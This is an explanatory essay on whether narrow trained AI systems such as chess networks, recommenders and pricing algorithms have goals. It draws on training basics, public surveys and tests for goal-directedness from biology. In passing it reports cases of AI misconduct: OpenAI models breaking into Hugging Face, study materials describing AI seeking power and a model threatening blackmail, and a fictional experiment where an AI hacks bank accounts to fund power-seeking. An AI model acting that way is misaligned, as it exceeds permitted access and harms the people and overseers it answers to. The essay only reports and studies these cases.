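# Whether narrow trained AI systems exhibit goal-like behaviour

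## Narrow systems, how they are trained, and six senses of "goal"

A narrow AI system is built and trained for a single task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, setting the price of an airline seat or picking the next video on a phone. A general-purpose model, like the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can handle many unrelated tasks, including drafting a contract, fixing a computer program and planning a holiday. People often say that narrow systems have no goals, and that a chess network just computes moves. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "goal", which has at least six meanings in this debate. Telling those meanings apart requires knowing roughly how developers make these systems and what the finished systems contain.

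### What makes a system narrow

Narrowness comes in degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale of generality from 0 to 5. A system at level 1 masters one specific task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. A level 2 system handles a set of related tasks with a common structure. A level 3 system works across domains that require different abilities, and a level 5 system can do everything human minds can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at level 1, a Waymo self-driving car at level 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3.

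On that scale, an image classifier belongs at level 1 because it only labels photographs from a fixed list. A chess network belongs there too, as does AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A recommender estimates which items a particular user will click on or watch, and ranks them. That is also one task, even though the items may cover any subject. A robot vacuum cleaner is nearer to level 2 because, like the car, it has several jobs within one domain: mapping the rooms, avoiding chair legs, covering the floor and returning to its charger.

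A narrow system can be highly skilled or large. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, the first test is whether a model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission then considers the range of tasks the model can do. A model trained only to transcribe speech, with ten times that much computation, passes the first test but does not count as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A chess model trained with the same amount of computation does not count either.

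The border between narrow and general systems is unclear in places. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes AlphaZero as narrow although it plays chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network is a level 1 system even if the learning method is broader. Image generators are harder to place. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an influential two-way split by Morris and colleagues that classes image generation as narrow, along with protein structure prediction, whereas the Commission would presume a large text-to-image model to be general-purpose. This dispute does not affect chess networks, pricing algorithms and recommenders, which are far enough from the border.

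A language model usually remains general-purpose when a company adapts it to one job. Developers do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of, say, insurance claims. Fine-tuning shifts the model's parameters, but most of what it learned from its original text is still there, and a user who asks the claims model for a poem will probably get one. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* likewise says that a model can have significant generality even if its developers tuned it to be particularly good at a specific task. The Commission also treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only in exceptional cases, where the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. An experiment on a fine-tuned language model is therefore an experiment on a general-purpose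 model, and any goals found in it may come more from its broad original training than from the narrow task.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

Most of these systems contain a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training adjusts them, the parameters are more or less random and the output is useless.

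In supervised learning, the developers already have the right answers. To train an image classifier, they collect photographs and label each one. The training program feeds in a photograph of a cat, and the network returns a probability for every label. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, the program turns the error into a single number, the loss, commonly by taking the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, which here is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probability on "cat" later reaches 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.51. After millions of these adjustments, the network also correctly labels photographs from outside the training set. The training objective, meaning the quantity that training adjusts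 the system to raise or lower, is the average loss. AlphaFold learned largely in this way from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and many recommenders learn from logs of what users clicked.

The classifier's answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions change the situation it faces, and the developers supply only a reward, not the right answer. The reward is a number that strengthens or weakens behaviour during training.

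In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The agent is a small program that can move up, down, left or right. The developer's code gives a reward of 1 when the agent enters the top right corner, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. The agent has no information about which square is rewarded.

Training has to produce a policy, which is a rule that gives a move for each square. Many methods do this by estimating the value of each square, which is the reward the agent can expect to collect from there onwards, with later reward counting for less. If each move reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, a reward of 1 that is *k* moves away is worth 0.9ᵏ. The shortest route from the starting corner takes four moves, so the reward is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66. By a six-move route it is worth 0.53. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy,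 2024) gives the same calculation for a gentler discount of 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The shorter route therefore has the higher value, without anyone having to program a preference for it.

At first every estimate is zero, and the agent wanders at random until it enters the rewarded corner. The learning algorithm then raises the estimate for the square the agent came from. A typical rule moves each estimate part of the way, say half, towards 0.9 times the estimate for the next square, with the rewarded corner fixed at 1. The estimate for the square next to the corner therefore rises from 0 to 0.45. When the agent next takes the same path, the estimate for the square one step further back rises from 0 to 0.20, because its neighbour's estimate is now above zero, and the neighbour's estimate rises to 0.68. Over repeated attempts, the estimates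 spread backwards across the grid until they settle near 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 along the shortest route. Meanwhile, the agent usually moves to the neighbouring square with the highest estimate, but occasionally moves at random in case there is a better route.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that an effective agent chooses actions by value rather than immediate reward. In the grid, every move except the last earns nothing, so immediate reward gives no guidance until the agent is one step from the end. The textbook treats a model of the environment, which lets a system predict the results of its actions, as optional. Some methods learn such a model, while others find a good policy by trial and error alone. Reinforcement learning therefore does not guarantee that the finished system looks ahead.

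Chess works on the same principle, but it has far too many positions for a table, so a network produces the estimates instead. The program usually trains by playing against itself and receives a reward only at the end of each game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Chess programs also tend to include a search that programmers write by hand. This code tries each legal move, then the possible replies, then the answers to those, and picks the move that comes out best. The network evaluates the positions that the search reaches. Here, "chess network" means the learned part and "chess program" means the network and the search together, because the answer to whether they have goals may well differ between the two.

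### What is left when training ends

Suppose the developer of the grid agent stops the training and deletes the line of code that gives the reward. The agent still walks to the top right corner. Reward changed the agent during training, but the finished agent doesn't use it to choose actions. Murphy distinguishes the policy, which chooses actions, from the learning algorithm, which uses the record of observations, actions and rewards to update the policy's parameters on a slower timescale. Once the developer switches off the learning algorithm, those parameters stay the same.

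The policy remains after training because it is the product. Value estimates remain if the system uses them to choose its moves, as the grid agent and most chess programs do. In other designs they only guide training, and developers can discard them afterwards. Search remains if the developers include it in the released system, but the network can run without it. Some systems continue training after release. If a company retrains its recommender every night on the previous day's clicks, the training objective keeps changing the policy for as long as the service runs.

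It is therefore imprecise to say that a finished chess network is trying to maximise its reward, because it receives no reward when it plays after training. The claim may fairly describe how the network came to play as it does, but what it now steers towards, if anything, is a separate question, and the answer can differ from what the reward specified.

### Six things "it has a goal" can mean

1. The makers' purpose: what the people who built the system, or who run it, want from it.
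2. The training objective: the quantity that training adjusted the system to raise or lower.
3. Goal-directed behaviour: the system steers towards an outcome, and changes course when the old course stops leading there.
4. A represented goal: something inside the system encodes an outcome and helps to determine what the system does.
5. A drive: the system tends to seek survival, resources or control, whatever its particular task.
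6. A felt desire: the system experiences wanting something.

The literature sometimes conflates these senses. In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto propose the reward hypothesis, which says that "what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. This has been very useful for setting up engineering problems, but it is too weak a test of whether a trained network has a goal, because every product of reinforcement learning would have one by definition, however it behaved after training.

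Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "goal" more broadly. They credit AlphaGo with a single goal, to maximise its probability of winning, and do not require an agent to have humanlike mental states. They point out that a robot can cross a room and do complex work there without humanlike beliefs about the room. Their usage fits goal-directed behaviour fairly well, and leaves open what happens inside the machine and whether it has any experiences.

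A thermostat has a goal in some of the six senses but not in others. Its makers' purpose is to keep a room comfortable. An ordinary thermostat has no training objective, because nobody trained it. Its behaviour is goal-directed to a very small degree. If someone opens a window, the heating stays on for longer, but if the boiler fails, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room. It does have a represented goal, on the definition above, because the setting on the dial stands for 20 degrees and turning the dial changes how the device behaves. It seems better to accept this result than to narrow the definition, because little follows from it. A thermostat has no drive of any kind and does nothing to stop its owner from unplugging it, and hardly anyone would ascribe felt desire to it.

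The chess network is almost the opposite case. Its makers may want to win tournaments, help people study the game or publish a paper about a learning method, and only the first of these is the same as winning. Its training objective depends on how it was trained. A network that learned by self-play had an objective based on wins and losses, while one that learned from records of expert games had the objective of predicting the expert's next move. The two might play much the same chess, so one cannot infer the training objective from the behaviour, or vice versa.

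The network appears to steer towards winning, since it meets an unexpected reply with a new line of attack, but a very large store of good habits could produce the same behaviour. The grid agent illustrates the difficulty. Suppose its policy is a table with one arrow per square. If we move the agent to another square, it still gets to the corner. But if we block its path with a wall that was not there in training, the arrow still points into the wall and the agent gets stuck. How much recovery from disturbances is enough to count as steering towards a goal is partly a matter of definition, for which researchers have proposed formal measures.

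The contrast with the thermostat is sharpest for a represented goal. Anyone can read the thermostat's setting from the dial, because an engineer put it there. A chess program's hand-written search contains an explicit test for checkmate, which is just as easy to find. The network on its own contains only parameters. If a pattern in its activity encodes a future position that the present move is meant to bring about, no programmer wrote that pattern, and someone has to look for it.

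A drive would appear whatever the task was. A chess network protects its king, gathers material and restricts its opponent, which resembles seeking survival, resources and control, but these behaviours are all part of the task. A network that can only output chess moves also cannot act to prevent itself from being switched off, so its play is little evidence for or against a drive to survive.

The makers can state their purpose, and the training code contains the training objective, so discovering them requires no experiment. Goal-directed behaviour, represented goals and drives require evidence, because developers do not write them into a trained network and cannot tell by reading its code whether they are there. The following sections examine the evidence for these three. They leave out felt desire because there is no agreed test for experience in a machine, and because a system could steer,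 plan or resist interference whether or not it felt anything.

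## The belief that narrow AI has no goals

Someone who says a chess program has no goals could be denying any of the six things listed above. The writers who come closest to saying this deny only some of them, and accept that such programs have goals in at least one sense. It is harder to tell how many members of the public share the belief, because researchers have mostly asked about related questions, such as whether AI can plan or whether it only follows orders.

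### Statements of the belief

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Archer and Suhendra (2026) use the chess engine as their example of a machine that nobody suspects of rebellion. Ken Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. They say that older AI systems carry out their instructions literally. A chess engine can beat any human, but it cannot recognise that a game is pointless, because it works in a closed world where "the goal is fixed in advance" and every situation it meets is a legal position. A general agent has to cope with situations that its builders did not foresee. They argue that pursuing a goal in those situations includes being able to reconsider whether the plan still makes sense. They think that language models cannot do this either, so they see OpenAI's models breaking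 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign of the models' limited generality, not a case of AI going rogue.

Archer and Suhendra therefore accept that a chess engine has a goal, at least in the sense that its makers gave it one. They imply that it has no drive. They mainly deny that it can question a goal and take responsibility for it, an ability outside the six senses. This is a demanding test. A clerk who stamps forms all day without wondering what they are for is still trying to get through the pile, and will look for another stamp if the first one runs dry. If the clerk has a goal, a chess engine's inability to question its goal is no reason to say it lacks one.

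The idea of a goal fixed in advance also fits a hand-written chess search better than a trained network, whose developers fixed only the reward or the loss. Many narrow systems don't work in a closed world either. A pricing algorithm faces rivals who change their own prices, and a recommender faces users whose tastes shift.

In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. He argues that the goals themselves come from elsewhere: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He had already used these words on the website Edge, as quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). Pinker thinks people expect clever machines to seek power because human reasoning comes bundled with a wish to dominate rivals, which he attributes to evolution rather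 than to intelligence itself. He adds that the programs of the 2010s could drive cars, caption photographs and win at Go, but that each was an "idiot savant" and none had tried to take over the laboratory.

Pinker denies that AI has an inherent drive for power, but his definition of intelligence requires a goal, since there can be no means without an end. He also describes software as modules that can pursue various goals in various domains, so his argument does not support the view that a Go program has no goals at all. If goals are separate from intelligence, we cannot infer from a system's cleverness that it wants power. The same reasoning, which he does not take this far, means we cannot infer from a system's narrowness that it has no goals. We have to look at how systems have behaved. The Hugging Face break-in makes his remark about the laboratory look dated, but it involved general-purpose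 models, so it tells us little about the narrow programs he had in mind.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, treats the broader claim that machines can't have goals as a myth. The institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the counterexample of a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is "most economically explained as a goal to hit a target". The missile is a threat to the person it is chasing whether or not we say it has a goal.

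The heat-seeking missile reply concerns goal-directed behaviour, such as turning when the aircraft turns, rather than felt desire. It refutes the claim that no machine can have a goal in this sense. It does not answer Pinker, because a missile has no drive. We also learn little from it about trained systems, because engineers built the missile to follow heat and knew before launch what it would steer towards.

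"Most economically explained" is also a fairly weak standard. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain a complicated thing, which are by its physical mechanism, by what it is designed for, or by treating it as an agent with intentions. People can use the third whenever it helps them predict what the thing will do, and it sometimes helps with a thermostat. The missile example therefore shows that talking about goals can be useful, but it does not show whether anything inside the missile represents the target.

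These writers disagree less than their titles suggest. None denies that a narrow system can steer towards an outcome, and none discusses whether a trained network contains a represented goal. They disagree about how much a goal in the behavioural sense should worry us. Pinker considers an AI system that floods a town because it was told to keep the water level behind a dam steady. He replies that understanding what people mean is part of intelligence, so a system clever enough to be a threat would know better. Archer and Suhendra likewise hold that a truly general intelligence would stop to clarify an absurd command. Whatever its merits for general systems, this argument is no reassurance about narrow ones, which on both accounts lack that kind of judgement.

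### How common the belief is

The best evidence on what people think of particular narrow systems comes from Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They recruited US adults online, balanced the sample by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 975 who passed all four attention checks. Each person rated 13 entities drawn at random from a list of 26. Fourteen of the 26 were AI systems, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software, the game-player AlphaZero and ChatGPT. The other twelve included a plate, a rock, a corporation and an adult human.

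Participants saw a picture and read a two-sentence description of each entity. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far it can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. The agency score is the average of the two ratings.

Participants rated the agency of an adult human at 93.72 and that of a rock at 4.01. The AI systems all fell in between, from 21.85 for Jennie, a companion robot puppy, to 39.42 for Cicero, Meta's program for the strategy game Diplomacy. Cicero and AlphaZero, which only play board games, scored above ChatGPT and the two other chatbots by a small but statistically significant margin, and above the Roomba, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and the image generator DALL-E by a larger one.

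It is unclear from Cicero's mean score of 39 out of 100 whether people think it has goals. The score for a human toddler was not significantly different, and few people doubt that a toddler reaching for a biscuit has a goal. Toddlers probably scored low because of the question about self-control, which may also have lowered the machines' scores. The mean could also hide a split, since it would be about 40 whether everyone answered 40 or two-fifths of the participants answered 100 and the rest answered 0. However, the result makes it unlikely that nearly everyone regards a game-playing program as no more goal-directed than a rock.

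The descriptions may account for part of the ranking. Ladak and colleagues told participants that AlphaZero can "develop and employ advanced gaming strategies", that Cicero can negotiate, cooperate and use deceptive strategies, and that Jennie has realistic movements, facial expressions and vocalisations. Participants who had never heard of Cicero had little other information to judge it by. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because AgentGPT, a program that carries out tasks by itself, scored lower than Cicero even though the researchers described it as able to "achieve complex goals".

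*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 2,519 US adults, conducted in October 2025. Of these, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33.3% disagreed and 25.2% neither agreed nor disagreed. Only 7.4% strongly agreed and 7.8% strongly disagreed. The researchers had introduced generative AI to respondents as "a tool", which may have encouraged some of them to agree.

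Someone could agree with that statement and still believe that AI has goals. A satnav does only what the driver tells it, but it still finds another route to the destination when a road is closed. People who agree are denying that the system chooses its own ends, which is closer to denying that it has a drive. Their other answers suggest that many had no settled view. About 65% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. Since that figure and the 41.5% add up to more than 100%, at least 7% must have agreed both that AI only follows orders and that it should be held responsible.

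Neither survey includes a direct question about whether narrow systems have goals. The closest question is about language models and comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a series of polls of US adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from 2021 and 2023. In mid-2023, 1,099 people rated how much current language models have each of 14 capacities, from 0 to 100. "Deciding their own goals" averaged 41.6, "having their own motivations" 42.8 and "seeking power" 44.1, compared with 57.7 for thinking analytically. In another poll that year, people gave "the average AI" 4.04 out of 10 for having intentions, which was not significantly different from the result in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

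"Deciding their own goals" is different from having a goal. Someone who believes that a chess program pursues the goal its makers gave it could answer 0 without contradicting themselves.

Answers also vary considerably between studies. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that put similar questions to Americans without specialist knowledge of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. It grouped having intentions with free will, thoughts, beliefs and self-awareness. The average for these five was 2.14 in November 2024 and 2.19 in August 2025. This is equivalent to about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, roughly half of what Anthis and colleagues found for goals and motivations. The gap may come from the wording, the exclusion of people with technical knowledge or two more years of experience with chatbots.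 Any single percentage for how many people think AI has no goals would therefore depend heavily on the question. A better survey would name a chess program, a pricing algorithm and a recommender, and ask separately whether each works towards an outcome, chooses that outcome itself and would resist being stopped.

### Perceived goals and perceived risk

The AIMS poll of mid-2023 supports in one respect the idea that people who think AI has goals are more afraid of it, and appears to contradict it in another. The poll was taken early in the public's experience with chatbots. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) ran a factor analysis on the 14 capacities the poll asked about, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. A loading near 1 means a question is closely tied to its group. "Seeking power" (0.86), "having their own motivations" (0.85) and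 "deciding their own goals" (0.74) fell into the same group, while "being friendly with humans" and "maintaining human-safe goals" fell into another.

People who thought that language models set their own goals also tended to think that the models sought power. The two ideas are distinct, since a system could set itself the goal of writing a good sonnet without seeking power, but the public seems to link them.

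Yet people who saw more mind in language models overall felt less threatened by AI and were less inclined to support bans on developing it further. This may be because of how Pauketat and colleagues measured mind. Their index averages all 14 capacities, most of which are neutral or reassuring, such as being rational or upholding human values, so someone who thinks of ChatGPT as sensible and kind would get a high score. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people find AI less threatening when they think it has goals of its own. Testing that would require comparing the threat answers with only the three questions about power, motivations and goals. The direction of cause is also unknown. The researchers point out that feeling threatened might make people less willing to see a mind in AI, or seeing a mind might make them feel less threatened.

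People's judgments of moral responsibility do not closely follow perceived agency either. Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Cicero had the highest agency score of any AI system but scored fairly low on this measure. The Tesla scored highest of the AI systems at 54.58, about level with a chimpanzee, and the Roomba scored lowest at 23.20. AI systems seen as having more agency were generally held more responsible, but the link was weaker than among the other entities. Perhaps people were thinking about the damage each system could do, since a car, unlike a Diplomacy program, can kill someone.

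Surveys of this kind cannot show whether a belief about goals causes a belief about risk, because that requires changing how people think of a system and seeing what else changes. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this for recommenders, a narrow system, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave US adults with no computer science background seven or eight pages of articles about either recommenders or language models, and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Each set of articles came in two versions. One presented the AI as an agent that did human-sounding things, so recommenders were "smart engines" that make predictions. The other described recommenders as "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions.

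The difference in wording had little or no effect. Before and after reading, participants rated how far they agreed with statements about humans losing control of AI. They also ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various mishaps. For the recommender articles, the answers about losing control were 4.9 times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The ratio for the AI's responsibility was 4.3. By convention, a ratio above 3 counts as moderate evidence of no effect. The ratios for language models were 1.9 and 2.8, too low to settle the matter, although pooling the two technologies gave ratios above 7.

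This is good evidence that changing the verbs and grammar does not frighten people, at least in one sitting. It is weaker evidence about goals, because readers of the livelier version learned that recommenders strongly influence what people buy and watch, but not that a recommender might pursue something its owners did not intend. Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group articles that did make such claims, describing AI systems seeking power and a model that threatened blackmail. These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but their answers about losing control did not clearly change.

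Hou and colleagues did not analyse another difference in the raw scores. All the groups began at about 3.2 out of 5 on the loss-of-control statements. After reading, the two recommender groups averaged 2.44 and 2.49, and the two language-model groups 2.88 and 2.81. The fall means little, because the second set of statements was more extreme. But every group answered the same statements, so the gap of about 0.4 between the technologies needs an explanation. People may find recommenders less alarming. Or one of the language-model articles may have raised those groups' scores, because it reported that nobody fully understands how these models work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands.

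A stronger presentation can change what people believe about a system's mind. Chen and colleagues showed people one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's three kinds of explanation. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, one as tools for particular tasks, and one as companions with intentions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, with a rating of 2.76 out of 7 across 40 capacities, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Those who saw the tool video trusted the models' answers more than those who saw the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31). Chen and colleagues did not ask about danger.

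The machine video had a different effect. In a second study, participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model whose replies sometimes contradicted themselves. They gave the same answer as the model about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. But when a reply contradicted itself, those who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Neither the tool video nor the machine video presented the model as having intentions, yet the tool video was associated with relatively high trust and the machine video with more caution. Believing that a system has no goals doesn't seem to lead to any particular attitude to its risks.

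A system's behaviour appears to matter more than people's descriptions of it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people in the UK and the US to judge a fictional crime in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In another, the user only tells it to make money, and the system chooses to hack. In the last, the system decides to seek power and hacks the accounts to pay for it. Each participant read one version and rated the blame and causal role of the user and the system from 0 to 100.

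| Who sets the goal | Who chooses the means | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 47.4 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User | AI | 73.7 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI | AI | 73.2 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 48.0 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose a criminal way to follow an innocent instruction than when the user asked for the crime, although it carried out the same hack. They blamed it almost no more when it also chose the goal, even though a system with its own plan to gain power is the classic frightening case. With just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The change in how much people blamed the user is easier to explain, since only the first user asked for a crime.

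People still judged the AI differently from a person. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as the main cause, even where the two had done the same thing. Adding the developer to the story reduced the causal role people gave the user, but not the AI's.

Most narrow systems resemble the middle version of the story, because people set the goal and the system works out how to reach it. For instance, an airline tells its pricing algorithm to raise revenue, and the algorithm chooses the fares. Carro and Lagnado did not test such systems, but if the finding carries over to them, the public could blame a pricing algorithm for raising revenue in a harmful way without believing that it had any goal of its own.

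## Tests for goal-directed behaviour

An airline's pricing algorithm could raise revenue without pursuing that goal, if its usual behaviour happened to suit the market. Finding out whether a system's behaviour is goal-directed therefore requires a test. Researchers have proposed several since the 1940s, most of them for animals and simple machines. These tests often give conflicting results, as they do for a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile, a digger wasp repeating its routine, and a chess network.

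### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed one of the earliest tests in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. They conceded that this was vague and made it more precise using negative feedback, where the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, which tends to shrink the gap. A torpedo that homes in on its target works this way. A clock fails the test even though people build it for a purpose, because its hands do not move towards a final condition.

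A thermostat passes because it responds to the difference between the room's temperature and the setting on the dial. A heat-seeking missile also passes because it turns to reduce the angle between its course and the source of heat. If it aims ahead of the aircraft, Rosenblueth and colleagues would class its behaviour as predictive, like that of a cat that runs to where the mouse will be.

The wasp is harder to judge. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She came out, dragged the cricket back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Keijzer (2013) recounts in *The Sphex story* that Fabre repeated this forty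 times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. She used feedback about where the cricket was, since she corrected its position every time, but having just inspected the burrow did not change what she did next.

It is unclear what the gap would be for a chess network. The network receives the new position after every reply, so it responds to what has changed, but a checkmate that has not happened yet cannot send a signal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, raises the same difficulty about salmon, which swim back to the stream where they hatched. A salmon whose stream has dried up still heads for it, although nothing there can send a signal. Perhaps the network's own estimate of its winning chances serves as an error signal. Finding out would require looking inside the network, which the 1943 test was designed to avoid.

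### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a test based on observable behaviour, and he picked out two features, persistence and plasticity, neither of which requires a mind. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which follows him, defines persistence as the tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity as the tendency to find that trajectory from many starting points. McShea (2012) argues in *Upper-directed systems* that thermostats, torpedoes and food-seeking organisms all show both features because each moves within a larger structure that directs it.

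A thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature after a disturbance or from a cold start, but only by switching the heating on or off. A heat-seeking missile recovers from gusts and can approach from many angles, as long as its sensor can detect the target's heat.

Fabre's wasp scores very highly on persistence. "Her persistence vanquished mine", he wrote. But she lacks plasticity, because she has one way of getting a cricket underground and never leaves out a step. Cognitive scientists have therefore retold the story for decades to show that insects are automata.

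The popular version of the wasp story leaves out half the evidence, an omission Keijzer traced to a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Fabre also tried moving the cricket during the inspection at a second colony of the same species, and after two or three repetitions the wasps began to drag their crickets straight in. At a third site, the wasp repeated the inspection every time. Two American naturalists, the Peckhams, also found a wasp that gave up the inspection after several trials. The same kind of animal could therefore pass or fail depending on which colony the experimenter visited and how long the trial lasted, which is a good reason not to judge a type of system by one disturbance of one specimen.

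A chess network can win from thousands of positions and by many routes, but most of those positions resemble ones from its training, where stored habits would work as well as pursuing a goal. Disturbances that did not occur in training are more informative, and experimenters have tested trained agents with them.

The main problem with Nagel's test is that too many things pass it. A marble passes, for example, because it rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim and returns there after a push. Nagel added a condition to exclude behaviour that follows from simple physical law, but Okasha finds this condition obscure. He thinks no version of the approach so far excludes the marble, identifies a single goal for each process and also covers cases like the salmon's.

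The test may also exclude too much. People abandon their goals, get distracted and change their minds, but we still count their actions as goal-directed. Okasha suggests this is because the actions come from an inner representation of the goal. If he is right, persistence and plasticity are evidence of goal-directedness but do not define it.

### The intentional stance

Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating a thing as an agent with beliefs and desires. Okasha explains that, on Dennett's view, there is no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it, so the only question is whether the stance is useful.

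*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of some of Dennett's own examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is an easier case. It plays Go well even without a search, and it only reacts to the board. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing its goal takes one short sentence, "it wants to win at the game of go". The same is true of a chess network.

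The stance works for the missile too, if we pick the right goal. The missile will chase a decoy flare, which we can predict by assuming that it wants to reach the strongest heat source rather than to destroy aircraft. Assuming that the wasp wants the cricket in the burrow predicts the behaviour of Fabre's first colony poorly, but works better for his second.

However, predicting a system's behaviour correctly does not show how the system works. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which makes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule about where it can see horizontal lines. Someone who thought it surveyed the ground and planned a route would have correctly predicted where it ended up but been wrong about the cause.

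The usefulness of the stance also depends on what else we know about the system. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned a video game by playing against itself. Once we know how it trained, we can guess which tricks it has never met and where it will fail, so assuming that it is trying to win no longer gives us the best predictions. A judgement that a system has a goal may therefore partly reflect our ignorance of how it works. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, avoid this problem by asking whether the system's physical dynamics are consistent with reading it as a rational agent that has beliefs and pursues a goal, instead of comparing that explanation with others.

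### The devaluation test

Psychologists face a similar problem with rats. A rat trained to press a lever for food may be pressing it to get the food, or it may have formed a habit that no longer depends on the food. The rat behaves the same way in both cases until the food loses its value.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. The researchers later gave them free access to that flavour for 45 minutes, then counted how often they pressed the lever when pressing earned nothing. On another day they repeated the test after filling the mice up on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever used to deliver. The reward has to be absent during the test because otherwise the mice could learn from tasting the food that it was no longer worth the effort, and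 the experiment would not show whether they were already acting on what they knew.

*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* tested rats with two levers, one for food pellets and one for sugar solution. After one reward lost its value, each rat's index was the number of presses on the lever for the still-valued reward, minus the number on the other lever, divided by the total. A rat that presses the first lever 30 times and the second 10 times scores (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5. A rat that ignores the change in value presses both equally and scores 0.

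Okasha reports that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson requires a second kind of sensitivity. If the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn the change. Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to reason about cause and effect.

Fabre's experiment is closer to a test of Dickinson's second requirement than to a devaluation test. It tests whether the wasp can learn that another inspection achieves nothing, but the cricket is still useful to her after being moved a few inches. A devaluation test would have to make the cricket useless to her young and check whether she still stored it.

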